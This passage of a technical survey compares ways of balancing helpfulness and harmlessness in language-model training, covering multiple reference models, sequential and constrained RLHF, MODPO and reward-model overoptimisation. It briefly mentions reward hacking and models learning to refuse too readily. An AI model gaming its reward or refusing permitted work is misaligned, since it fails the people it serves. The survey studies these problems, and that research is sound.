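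Aminian and colleagues note that a response has zero probability in the geometric mixture if even one reference gives it zero probability. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence replaces the geometric mixture with the plain average, which keeps every response that at least one reference can produce. In the example, the sedative answer has a probability of one quarter under the average.

The harmonic mixture comes from multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), an earlier method by Le and colleagues. They had no exact solution, so they maximised a lower bound on the objective, which in effect replaces the geometric mean with the weighted harmonic mean, 1 / (α₁/π₁ + … + α_K/π_K). A harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so the bound overstates the penalty, most of all for responses on which the references disagree.

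The two solutions can differ greatly when one reference has a small share. If the safety-tuned model's share falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the geometric mixture produces C only 1.4 times as often as the sedative answer, while the harmonic mixture produces C 39 times as often. Under the harmonic rule, a reference with a small share can still almost rule out a response. Some safety teams might want that, but it doesn't match the stated weights.

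Aminian and colleagues also bounded the loss from estimating the reward from n preference pairs. If the reward is bounded and the references cover the relevant responses, the loss on the regularised objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate others had proved for a single reference.

### Choosing the share of each reference

The exact solution takes the shares as given, and Le and colleagues offered two ways to set them. One gives every reference an equal share. The other sets new shares for each pair of responses in the training data, with larger shares for references whose log-probabilities for the two responses differ more.

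Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, object that equal shares ignore differences in quality, and that the second method computes its shares from the same labelled pair it then trains on. But the formula uses the absolute gap, so the shares don't depend on which response the annotator preferred. A clearer fault is that the method gives a confident reference a large share even when that reference is wrong.

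They tested four alternatives:

- weighting each reference by its average confidence on held-out pairs
- weighting it by its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it gives the preferred response the higher probability
- weighting it by its confidence on the previous batch of training data
- choosing one reference per batch by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, which here favours references whose batches improved validation accuracy

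Wu and Echarghaoui trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, using seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often the trained model gave the preferred response in a test pair the higher probability, after adjusting for length. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety and helpfulness comparisons, all four alternatives beat Le and colleagues' pair-by-pair weighting. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with longer responses, both pair-by-pair weighting and weighting by confidence on the previous batch produced invalid gradients within five batches.

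Weighting by confidence did poorly because Phi-3-Medium, the most confident reference, received most of the weight and was often wrong. Thompson sampling had little to learn from because the measured accuracy did not change in at least 30–40% of batches. It also changed the reference from batch to batch, which changed the direction of the penalty. Weighting by accuracy worked best of the four, and its weights were the closest to equal.

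However, on SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO with a single reference did better than all of these methods for six of the seven possible references. On UltraFeedback, only weighting by accuracy beat single-reference DPO, and the margin was not clearly significant. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that a reference mainly keeps the text coherent, while the preference data supply nearly all of the useful signal.

Wu and Echarghaoui's experiment does not test the main claim for this approach. All seven references were general-purpose chat models, and none was chosen to supply an aim missing from the preference data. The test measured the model's agreement with the same kind of preferences it had trained on. It shows that extra references did not help a small model learn one set of preferences. A fairer test would train on helpfulness alone, add a safety-tuned reference and measure harmlessness. They also trained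 for only one pass through the data, did not fully tune β, and used either the harmonic mixture or a weighted sum of separate DPO losses instead of the exact solution. They report that earlier experiments by Le and colleagues and by Aminian and colleagues used only two references, so there is little evidence on using more than two.

### A second reference for stability

A training method with two references does not always have two aims. He and colleagues penalise distance from the starting model, π₀, and from the current policy, π_t, which changes with every update. Standard PPO treats these separately, with a KL penalty towards π₀ and clipping to keep each update close to π_t. As training moves π_t away from π₀, fewer and fewer policies are close to both. He and colleagues replace the two restrictions with one objective:

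E[A] − β [α KL(π || π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t)]

This is a single penalty towards the geometric mixture of π₀ and π_t, by the same derivation as before. The algorithm, DAR, samples responses from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to (π₀/π_t)^α × exp(A/β), up to a cap, where A is the advantage.

Across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4-Turbo preferred DAR's responses to the starting model's in an average of 92.4% of comparisons, and GRPO's in 85.2%. Most of the difference came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of its comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmlessness the two were almost level, at 85.8% and 85.5%.

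The starting model is included to limit reward hacking, and the current policy is included to keep updates small. Reducing α improved the results but lengthened the responses. At α = 0, with no penalty towards the starting model, the responses became needlessly long and 8% of them lacked an end-of-sequence token. The training aim still comes entirely from the reward, so this is not a regularisation-based approach to multi-objective alignment, even though the objective has the same form.

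### Training for one aim after another

Developers who have no suitable reference can train one. In sequential alignment, they train a policy for one aim and then use it as the reference while training for the next.

Wachi and colleagues call their version SACPO. They want to maximise helpfulness, r, while keeping average safety, g, above a chosen level. Under mild conditions, this has the same solution as maximising r + λg for the right value of λ. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is proportional to

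π_ref × exp(r/β) × exp(λg/β)

The first two factors, once normalised, are the policy that results from training for helpfulness alone. Call it π_r. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π_r × exp(g / (β/λ))

This solves a second problem with reward g, reference π_r and penalty strength β/λ. Training for helpfulness and then for safety therefore gives the same optimum as training for both at once.

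In the dog example, the sedative answer is 2 points more helpful than answer C, so with β = 2 and λ = 1 the first stage divides the odds of C against the sedative answer by 2.7. C is 8 points more harmless, so the second stage multiplies those odds by 55. Together the two stages multiply the odds by 20, as does a single round of training on the sum with β = 2.

The two stages can be done in either order, at least in theory, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The result depends on the form of the KL penalty, since the proof uses the identity exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b). With other measures of distance, the two stages may not give the joint optimum.

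Working in stages lets developers use different data and algorithms for each aim. The helpfulness and safety datasets need not share any prompts. One stage can use DPO and the other KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each response rather than pairs of responses. Developers can also test the model before starting the second stage.

Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on a version of SafeRLHF with more than 30,000 expert comparisons, in which annotators ranked each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains a reward model and a safety model, then uses PPO to adjust the policy and λ together. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used separate prompts because, in early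 tests on the harmful prompts alone, GPT-4 had rated safe models as more helpful than people did.

Training for helpfulness with either DPO or KTO and then for safety with DPO made the model much safer and only slightly less helpful. Both versions beat Safe RLHF on both aims. Varying β/λ moved the model along the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Using KTO for the safety stage worked significantly worse, and Wachi and colleagues could only guess that KTO does not suit safety training. Each of the 83 safety prompts accounts for 1.2 percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little.

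Reversing the order gave broadly comparable models, as the theory predicts, but not identical ones. They differed most noticeably when the safety stage came first and the helpfulness stage used β/λ = 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the model could not represent the optimal policy or that DPO did not reach it. Either would break the equivalence, because the second stage starts from whatever policy the first stage produced. Their theory also gives a reason for caution with weak penalties, because the upper bounds on lost reward and on safety violations grow exponentially with the estimation errors divided by β.

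SACPO does not include a method for finding the right λ, and each new value requires running the second stage again. To reduce the computation needed, Wachi and colleagues trained one model with a deliberately large λ and averaged its parameters with those of the helpfulness-only model in different proportions. This worked better than averaging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety.

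### A margin inside the preference loss

DPO, which Wachi and colleagues use within each stage, can also handle several aims in a single stage. For a pair in which annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the ordinary DPO loss is

−log σ(β [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)])

where h(y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The quantity βh(y) acts as the policy's implicit reward. Minimising the loss makes that reward predict the annotators' choices.

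Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended this to several aims in a method called MODPO. With two aims and weights w₁ and w₂, the loss for a pair that annotators compared on the first aim is

−log σ((β/w₁) [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)] − (w₂/w₁) [r₂(y⁺) − r₂(y⁻)])

The first term is the DPO term, rescaled because the first aim now makes up only part of the total reward. The second term, called the *margin*, uses r₂, a reward model trained beforehand for the second aim. If y⁺ is also better on the second aim, the margin is positive, and the policy must separate the two responses further to reach the same loss. If y⁺ is worse on the second aim, the margin is negative, and the required separation shrinks or reverses.

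Suppose annotators compare the sedative answer with C on helpfulness alone. If the scores in the first table are treated as Bradley–Terry rewards, 88% of annotators prefer the sedative answer. Ordinary DPO with β = 1 would multiply its odds against C by 7.4. In MODPO with equal weights, the harmlessness scores of 1 and 9 give a margin of −8. The expected loss is then lowest when h is 3 lower for the sedative answer than for C, so its odds fall by a factor of 20. The margin outweighs the annotators' preference, so training makes the answer most of them preferred less likely.

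A weighted sum of the two rewards gives the same answer: 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3. Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so MODPO has the same optimal policy as multi-objective RLHF, which maximises the weighted sum by reinforcement learning. MODPO is therefore a borderline case. It fits the first section's definition of the regularisation-based approach because the second aim enters the loss as a margin, not as a reward that the policy is trained to raise by trial and error. But developers still need a reward model for every aim except one and still choose the weights of a sum.

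Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on safety, using a 10,000-example subset of the BeaverTails dataset, and on long answers to factual questions. They trained a separate model for each of several weightings and compared the resulting fronts.

- In a controlled safety test, two existing reward models stood in for human judges, so the true rewards were known. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily discovers that refusing is harmless. With the stronger penalty, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models also moved somewhat further from the starting model.
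- With real human preferences about safety and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO again had the better front.
- On long answers, MODPO did better for all three pairs of aims that they tried. Here the evaluation reused the reward models from training, so it shows how well each method optimised those models, and not whether people would prefer the answers.

MODPO also needed much less compute than multi-objective RLHF. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8 for safety, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 for long answers. MODPO is faster because it trains on a fixed set of responses instead of generating new ones. The reward model for the margin requires additional compute, but developers can reuse it for every weighting.

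*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares multi-objective RLHF with the method from Guo and colleagues' *Controllable Preference Optimization*, which it labels "MODPO" although it differs from Zhou and colleagues' method of that name. It reports 1,892 GPU hours for multi-objective RLHF and 406 for "MODPO", with average win rates of 63.8% and 69.0% respectively on one dataset and 31.4% and 34.1% on another. The comparison supports the claim that direct preference training takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it does not test Zhou and colleagues' margin.

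Wachi and colleagues criticise MODPO as inflexible because it requires the same training algorithm for every aim and needs responses that represent both aims for each prompt. The second criticism is weaker because the margin model can score responses that nobody has labelled for its aim.

### Whether the trade-off is hidden

Critics can object that this approach leaves the trade-off implicit in a model, instead of setting it with explicit weights as a weighted sum does. With a safety-tuned reference, the trade-off depends on the probability that the reference gives to every possible response, and nobody chose those probabilities individually.

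The objection does not apply to MODPO, which has explicit weights. SACPO also has an explicit number, β/λ, and Wachi and colleagues showed that changing it shifts the balance between the aims. The weights in a sum can be less informative than they look, as Liu and colleagues found with response length. A learned reward model is also a network whose judgements nobody specified one by one. A reference policy at least produces text, so developers can give it difficult prompts and read its answers before training starts.

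The objection is strongest when the reference is an existing model that someone else trained. If that model refuses too readily, has little medical knowledge or writes long introductions, the penalty favours those traits along with its safety. Developers can't remove one of these traits without retraining the reference.

The penalty also depends on wording. Suppose the safety-tuned model gives answer C 30% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand phrasings. A policy that always gives C has a divergence of 1.2 from that model if it uses all thousand phrasings equally often, and 8.1 if it always uses the same one. The two policies are equally safe, but the penalty is almost seven times as large for the second.

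## The case for constraints instead of fixed weights

A weighted sum and a penalty for moving away from a safety-tuned model both set a rate for trading one aim against another, but neither lets a developer specify how safe the model must be. Supporters of constraints argue that some aims should have a required minimum level. For example, a company may want answers that are harmless enough to release and, beyond that point, care only about how helpful they are.

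The constrained problem is to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref), subject to E[g] ≥ b

where r is the reward for the main aim, g is the score for the constrained aim, and b is the lowest acceptable average of g. Each further constrained aim adds its own score and threshold. Many papers use a cost c and require its average to stay below a limit, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

### A weight that training adjusts

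The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E[r] + λ(E[g] − b) − β KL(π || π_ref)

Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the λ that minimises it, usually by updating the two in turn. The policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable, so researchers call this primal–dual training. After each policy update, λ changes in proportion to the shortfall:

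new λ = λ + s(b − E[g]), or 0 if this is negative

where s is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the threshold and falls once the policy exceeds it.

As in Wachi and colleagues' SACPO, the best policy for any given λ maximises the weighted sum r + λg with the usual KL penalty. In its language-model experiment, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the multiplier times the cost from each response's reward, then performs one ordinary PPO update. The method is a form of aggregation in which training adjusts the weights. Although the subtracted term resembles a penalty, no reference policy encodes the constrained objective.

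Suppose the policy can give only two answers about the neighbour's dog: the sedative answer A (helpfulness 9, harmlessness 1) or answer C with its alternatives (helpfulness 7, harmlessness 9). The reference policy gives each answer half the time, β = 1, and the developer requires an average harmlessness of 8. The table shows the exact optimal policy for each λ, starting from 0, with s = 0.1.

| Round | λ | Probability of C | Average harmlessness | Change in λ |
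|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 1.95 | +0.605 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 94% | 8.56 | −0.056 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 92% | 8.33 | −0.033 |
| 4 | 0.516 | 89% | 8.15 | −0.015 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 88% | 8.05 | −0.005 |

The multiplier approaches 0.493, where the policy gives C 87.5% of the time and harmlessness averages exactly 8. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a real language model, where the multiplier rose while the model's average cost was above the limit, then fell.

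A developer who knew 0.493 in advance could use it as a fixed weight and get the same policy. But the two methods can give different policies when the reward models change. Suppose a new helpfulness model doubles the gap between A and C from 2 points to 4. If the weight stays at 0.493, the policy gives C only 49% of the time and average harmlessness falls to 4.9. Under the constraint, λ rises to 0.743 and average harmlessness stays at 8.

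Without a KL penalty, even the correct fixed weight may not be enough. At λ = 0.25, both answers in the example score 9.25, so the weighted sum is the same for every mixture of them, including one that always names the sedative. Only the threshold identifies the mixture with 87.5% C.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to helpfulness and harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*, which they believe was the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Annotators marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

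The reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model's loss includes the safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings. The labels push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which makes zero a natural threshold. A model trained on rankings alone has no such threshold, because adding 5 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged.

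Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran the whole process three times, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round onwards. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model higher than Alpaca-7B, by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness (Elo ratings summarise the results of pairwise comparisons). These gains do not measure the effect of the constraint alone, because new data and new reward models in every round also contributed to them.

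Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF directly with fixed weights by training on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With ν at 0.5 or below, or at 5 or above, one aim improved while the other got worse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still rated them below those of Safe RLHF. In theory, some fixed weight should reach the same optimum as Safe RLHF's final multiplier. Safe RLHF may have done better because they did not try the best fixed weight, or because changing the weight during training helped.

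In practice, the update rule differs from the simple one above. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multimodal extension, changes the logarithm of λ by α × λ × the average cost above the limit, where α is a learning rate. It estimates this cost with a moving average. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive but makes a small λ slow to recover, so if harmful answers return after a long safe period, the correction takes many updates. With α = 0.1 and a cost 2 points above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but only from 0.1 to 0.102.

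Later comparisons have been less favourable to Safe RLHF. Wachi and colleagues' two-stage method beat it on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B with Safe RLHF and with their own method, which rescales and combines the gradients of the two objectives. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, Safe RLHF raised the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 5.02 but the harmlessness score only from 1.78 to 1.83. The gradient method reached 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness.

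If zero is the safety boundary in these scores, as it is in Dai and colleagues' cost model, the starting model already met the constraint on average. Leaving harmlessness alone would then be correct. The lower helpfulness is harder to justify, because the method should be free to improve helpfulness once the constraint is met. Li and colleagues also argue that Safe RLHF often makes models harmless but unhelpful, but their figures do not show this. Later work on oscillation better supports their complaint that Safe RLHF is more complex and less stable than standard RLHF.

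### Holding each reward where it still tracks quality

Constraints can also limit how far training pushes a reward. A reward model measures quality well only up to a point, beyond which a higher reward goes with worse text. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this the *proxy point* and try to bring each reward to its proxy point and hold it there.

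They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, with two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the line matches the wording of a reference line, allowing for synonyms. The intent score measures whether the line has the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other metrics of vocabulary and diversity in place of human judgement.

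To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against that reward. Both times, the evaluation score rose and then fell. But the two rewards are correlated, so a run that maximises intent also changes METEOR. The peak in that run belongs to one combination of the two scores, and the same intent score may go with better or worse text when METEOR is different. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards and used the coordinates of its highest point as thresholds. These differed from the two separate peaks and gave better results.

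They tried several constrained objectives:

- **μ-PPO** stays as close as possible to the starting model while keeping each reward at or above its proxy point.
- **ξ-PPO** also stays close to the starting model, but requires each reward to equal its proxy point.
- **All-PPO** maximises the weighted sum of the rewards while keeping each at or below its proxy point.

The first two reverse the usual roles by maximising the negative KL divergence and using the reward models as constraints. In ξ-PPO, the multipliers can also be negative, so training can lower a reward that has passed its proxy point.

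Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. The tuning budgets were similar, since PPO used the best weights from ten initial runs and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. ξ-PPO also did better than fixed-weight PPO when training lasted three times as long. Weights that work for 128,000 steps can be wrong for 384,000, because a fixed weight keeps increasing a reward after further increases have stopped being useful. All-PPO did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation.

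The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made performance improve faster at first but level off too early. Raising them by 10% caused training to push the rewards past the useful range. Adjusting the thresholds during a single run with Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs no gradients, gave strong results with much less computation. However, few pairs of thresholds were achievable in this task, so the search may have started near a good one.

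The method needs the true measure of quality, or a good substitute, to find the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented it with a single learned reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most cautious estimate. The original experiments used GPT-2 and two text metrics, a setup far from current practice. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that an adapted version of the method collapsed on correctness.

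### Why training can oscillate

The policy and the multiplier λ each adjust to the other's previous state. While λ is low, the policy becomes more harmful. λ then rises and pushes harmlessness past the threshold, so λ falls and the policy becomes more harmful again. In the dog example, raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.3 keeps λ from ever settling. Average harmlessness eventually alternates between 8.39 and 7.61. Its mean over the rounds is exactly 8, but a developer who stops after a round at 7.61 releases a model that violates the constraint.

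*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* explains the problem with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player chooses x to maximise xy, the other chooses y to minimise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If the players start at x = 1 and y = 0 and both follow their gradients with a step size of 0.5, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.12, 1.25 and 1.40. A smaller step size slows the spiral but does not stop it.

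In alignment training, the KL penalty damps the policy's side of this motion, but the objective is still linear in λ, so the standard proof of convergence does not apply. Ordinary primal–dual methods generally guarantee only that the average of the policies from training approaches the solution. Developers need *last-iterate convergence*, which means that the final policy approaches the solution, because that is the policy they release.

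The paper's remedy, optimistic primal–dual training, corrects each update with a prediction of the next gradient. In the experiments, the update to the multiplier λ uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the shortfall in harmlessness was 3 points in the last round and is 2 now, the ordinary update uses 2 and the optimistic one uses 1. Because the shortfall is shrinking, λ rises more slowly and is less likely to overshoot.

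The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the reference policy gives every response some probability, and that at least one policy exceeds every threshold by some margin. Under these assumptions, with suitable step sizes, an upper bound on the combined error in the policy and the multipliers shrinks by a constant factor at each step. This result applies to policies that can represent any distribution over responses. For a neural network, the paper proves only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each policy update.

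The first test of the method used a problem with two possible responses, one earning a reward of 1 and the other 0. The constraint allows the policy to give the rewarded response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference itself. Ordinary primal–dual updates kept oscillating around this solution, while the optimistic version converged to it.

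They then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, choosing step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept competitive rewards, while the ordinary version ended with worse safety. This shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps, but the ordinary method might still work with well-chosen ones. The experiment also used standard PPO for the policy and applied the prediction only to the multiplier, so the proof does not cover this exact setup.

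*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier. This removes the multiplier as a source of oscillation, but the developer has to choose the size of the penalty.

### Objections to thresholds

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and critics can say that this is just choosing a weight in another form. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* supports this objection, because loosening the cost limit made its model more helpful and less harmless, as lowering a safety weight would. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off, and a reader cannot tell from that number what level of safety it represents.

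Dai and colleagues' threshold of zero has a clearer meaning because it comes from annotators' judgements of what is safe. It is only as reliable as the cost model, which classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but about 85% in the next two. A threshold also changes meaning when a developer replaces the model that scores the constrained aim. Unlike a weight, though, it keeps its meaning when the other rewards change.

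A threshold may also be impossible to meet. If the developer in the dog example required an average harmlessness of 11, no policy could reach it and λ would keep rising. With all four original responses available, the bare refusal (B) scores higher than C once λ exceeds 7, so the policy would end up refusing everything. Even an achievable threshold can force frequent refusals, since an average of 9.5 requires a bare refusal at least half the time.

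Capping the multiplier λ limits the damage when a threshold is out of reach, because λ stays at the cap and training optimises an ordinary weighted sum. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* sets a maximum for λ, and Moskovitz and colleagues use a function that keeps the multipliers for minimum thresholds between 0 and 1. The developer can see when λ is stuck at the cap, and can then lower the threshold or improve the data.

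The most serious objection is that the constraint holds only on average. In the dog example, the solution meets the threshold exactly, yet one answer in eight still names a sedative and a dose. Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint for every response to every prompt, then replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the strict version. In Li and colleagues' test on Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF's average score was on the safe side of the boundary, assuming the boundary is zero, but only 68% of its answers were harmless.

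A developer can reduce this problem by constraining the rate of harmful answers instead of the average score. If harmful answers count as 1 and all others as 0, a limit of 0.01 allows one harmful answer in a hundred, and very safe answers elsewhere cannot offset additional harmful ones. In the dog example, λ would then settle at about 6.6. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter alternatives. HC-RLHF replaces the average constraint with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

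None of these rules out a single harmful answer, but neither does a weighted sum or a safety-tuned reference.

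## Whether the two approaches solve the same problem

Wachi and colleagues showed that training for helpfulness and then for safety has, in theory, the same optimum as training for both at once. Their algebra applies whenever developers train a reference policy for one aim and then penalise distance from it while training for another. If the reference is the exact optimum for the first aim, the penalty has the same effect as adding that aim's reward to the score. In practice, references only approximate that optimum, and a model that someone else trained for other purposes may be far from it.

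### The identity line by line

Suppose developers train π₂ from the starting model π₀ to maximise a reward r₂, with a KL penalty of strength β₂. If training reaches the optimum,

π₂(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r₂(x, y)/β₂) / Z₂(x)

They then train the final policy π on another reward, r₁, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from π₂.

1. Taking logarithms of the formula for π₂ gives log π₂ = log π₀ + r₂/β₂ − log Z₂.
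2. The divergence KL(π || π₂) is the average of log π − log π₂ over the final policy's responses. Substituting for log π₂ turns it into KL(π || π₀) − E[r₂]/β₂ + log Z₂.
3. Multiplying by β and subtracting the result from E[r₁] gives the identity:

E[r₁] − β KL(π || π₂) = E[r₁ + (β/β₂) r₂] − β KL(π || π₀) − β log Z₂

The left side is the regularisation-based objective, and the right side is a weighted sum of rewards with the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. The term β log Z₂ varies between prompts but doesn't depend on π, so for any prompt the two objectives rank all policies in the same order.

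Penalising distance from a reference model trained on r₂ gives r₂ a weight of β/β₂ relative to r₁, where β is the strength of that penalty and β₂ is the strength of the penalty used to train the reference. With β = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.05, for example, each point of r₂ counts as much as two points of r₁. A reference trained with a weaker penalty has moved further towards high r₂, so staying close to it gives r₂ more weight.

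With several references, let β be the total strength of the penalty and α_k the share of reference k, which developers trained from π₀ on reward r_k with strength β_k. The shares add up to 1, so the penalties towards π₀ combine into a single one, and the objective equals

E[r₁ + Σ (βα_k/β_k) r_k] − β KL(π || π₀) + a constant for each prompt

This agrees with the geometric mixture in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

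### Three answers about the dog

We can check the identity on three answers to the question about the neighbour's dog, using new scores on a smaller scale. Here r₁ measures helpfulness, r₂ measures harmlessness, and β = β₂ = 1.

| | Refusal | Alternatives | Sedative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, r₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmlessness, r₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Starting model, π₀ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
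| Exact reference, π₂ | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| Final policy, r₁ alone with π₀ | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Final policy, r₁ + r₂ with π₀ | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 |
| Final policy, r₁ with exact π₂ | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 |
| Final policy, r₁ with an imperfect π₂ | 0.246 | 0.425 | 0.330 |

With aggregation, the summed rewards are 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying the starting probabilities by e, e² and e gives 1.359, 2.217 and 0.544, and dividing by their total gives the probabilities in the table. With the exact reference, multiplying 0.605, 0.363 and 0.033 by 1, e and e² and dividing by the total gives the same policy.

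The last row uses a reference that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Each is within seven percentage points of the exact value, yet the final policy gives the sedative answer 33% of the time instead of 13%. The penalty depends on logarithms of probabilities, so relative errors matter, and the reference's probability of 0.10 for the sedative answer is three times the exact value of 0.033. Training on r₁ then multiplies that probability by e², about 7.4, before normalisation.

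A faulty reward model affects both approaches equally. Suppose it wrongly gives the sedative answer +1 for harmlessness. All three answers now have the same r₂, so adding it to r₁ changes nothing, and the final policy gives the sedative answer 53% of the time. A reference fully trained on this reward is identical to π₀, so using it gives the same 53%. Occasional very large errors in the reward would also pass into a fully trained reference. A reference can avoid the error only if developers build it from something other than the faulty reward, such as human-written demonstrations, or stop its training early.

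### Any model can serve as a reward

The closed-form solution can also be solved for the reward:

r₂ = β₂ log(π₂/π₀) + β₂ log Z₂

Multiplying the log-ratio of a trained policy to its starting model by β₂ therefore recovers the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO relies on this implicit reward. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out.

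Nothing stops a developer from computing this log-ratio for a model that nobody trained on a reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, used this fact to analyse on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on them. Training minimises the divergence of the student from the teacher. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of any third model π_ref gives

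−KL(π || π_teacher) = E[log(π_teacher/π_ref)] − KL(π || π_ref)

Distillation is therefore KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with the log-ratio as the reward and β = 1. The choice of π_ref makes no difference, because its log-probability cancels. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the same objective without a third model, as the average log-probability under the teacher plus the student's entropy (a measure of how spread out its responses are). The objective is the same whether the teacher is placed in the reward or the penalty.

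The same step works when there is a separate reward r₁. For any reference π₂,

E[r₁] − β KL(π || π₂) = E[r₁ + β log(π₂/π₀)] − β KL(π || π₀)

This holds exactly, however π₂ was obtained, as long as the models give positive probability to every response π can produce. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) states this condition for each token. A reference always adds some reward to the objective, and the practical question is how well that reward matches the developer's aim.

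### When training falls short of the optimum

In the example, the imperfect reference is close to what training would produce if the model learned only 40% of each gap in r₂. Its log-ratios put the sedative answer about 0.8 points below the other two, whereas r₂ puts it 2 points below. The developer might not notice the error, because this reference scores 0.763 on its own training objective, E[r₂] − KL(π₂ || π₀), and the exact one scores 0.810. The shortfall of 0.05 grows to 0.13 on the combined objective after training on r₁, because r₁ favours the sedative answer, which the reference does not suppress enough.

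*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bounds this kind of loss for a related method that multiplies separately trained policies together. If no response's log-probability is wrong by more than L, the loss is at most 2e^C × L, where C limits how far the policies are from the reference. The bound depends on the largest error for any response, however rare, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a small bound. Shi and colleagues note that their analysis mostly ignores errors that arise because a neural network can't represent every distribution.

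A teacher that is an exact optimum would also preserve the direction of training. According to *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), a student that starts from π₀ and learns to match such a teacher has the same gradient as one trained directly on the teacher's reward, multiplied by a constant. The paper estimates this constant at 0.20 to 0.77 for teachers that diverge from π₀ by 0.02 to 0.30 nats per token, so the student would take smaller steps in the same direction. An incompletely trained teacher can also change the direction, because the fraction of the reward it is missing can vary between responses.

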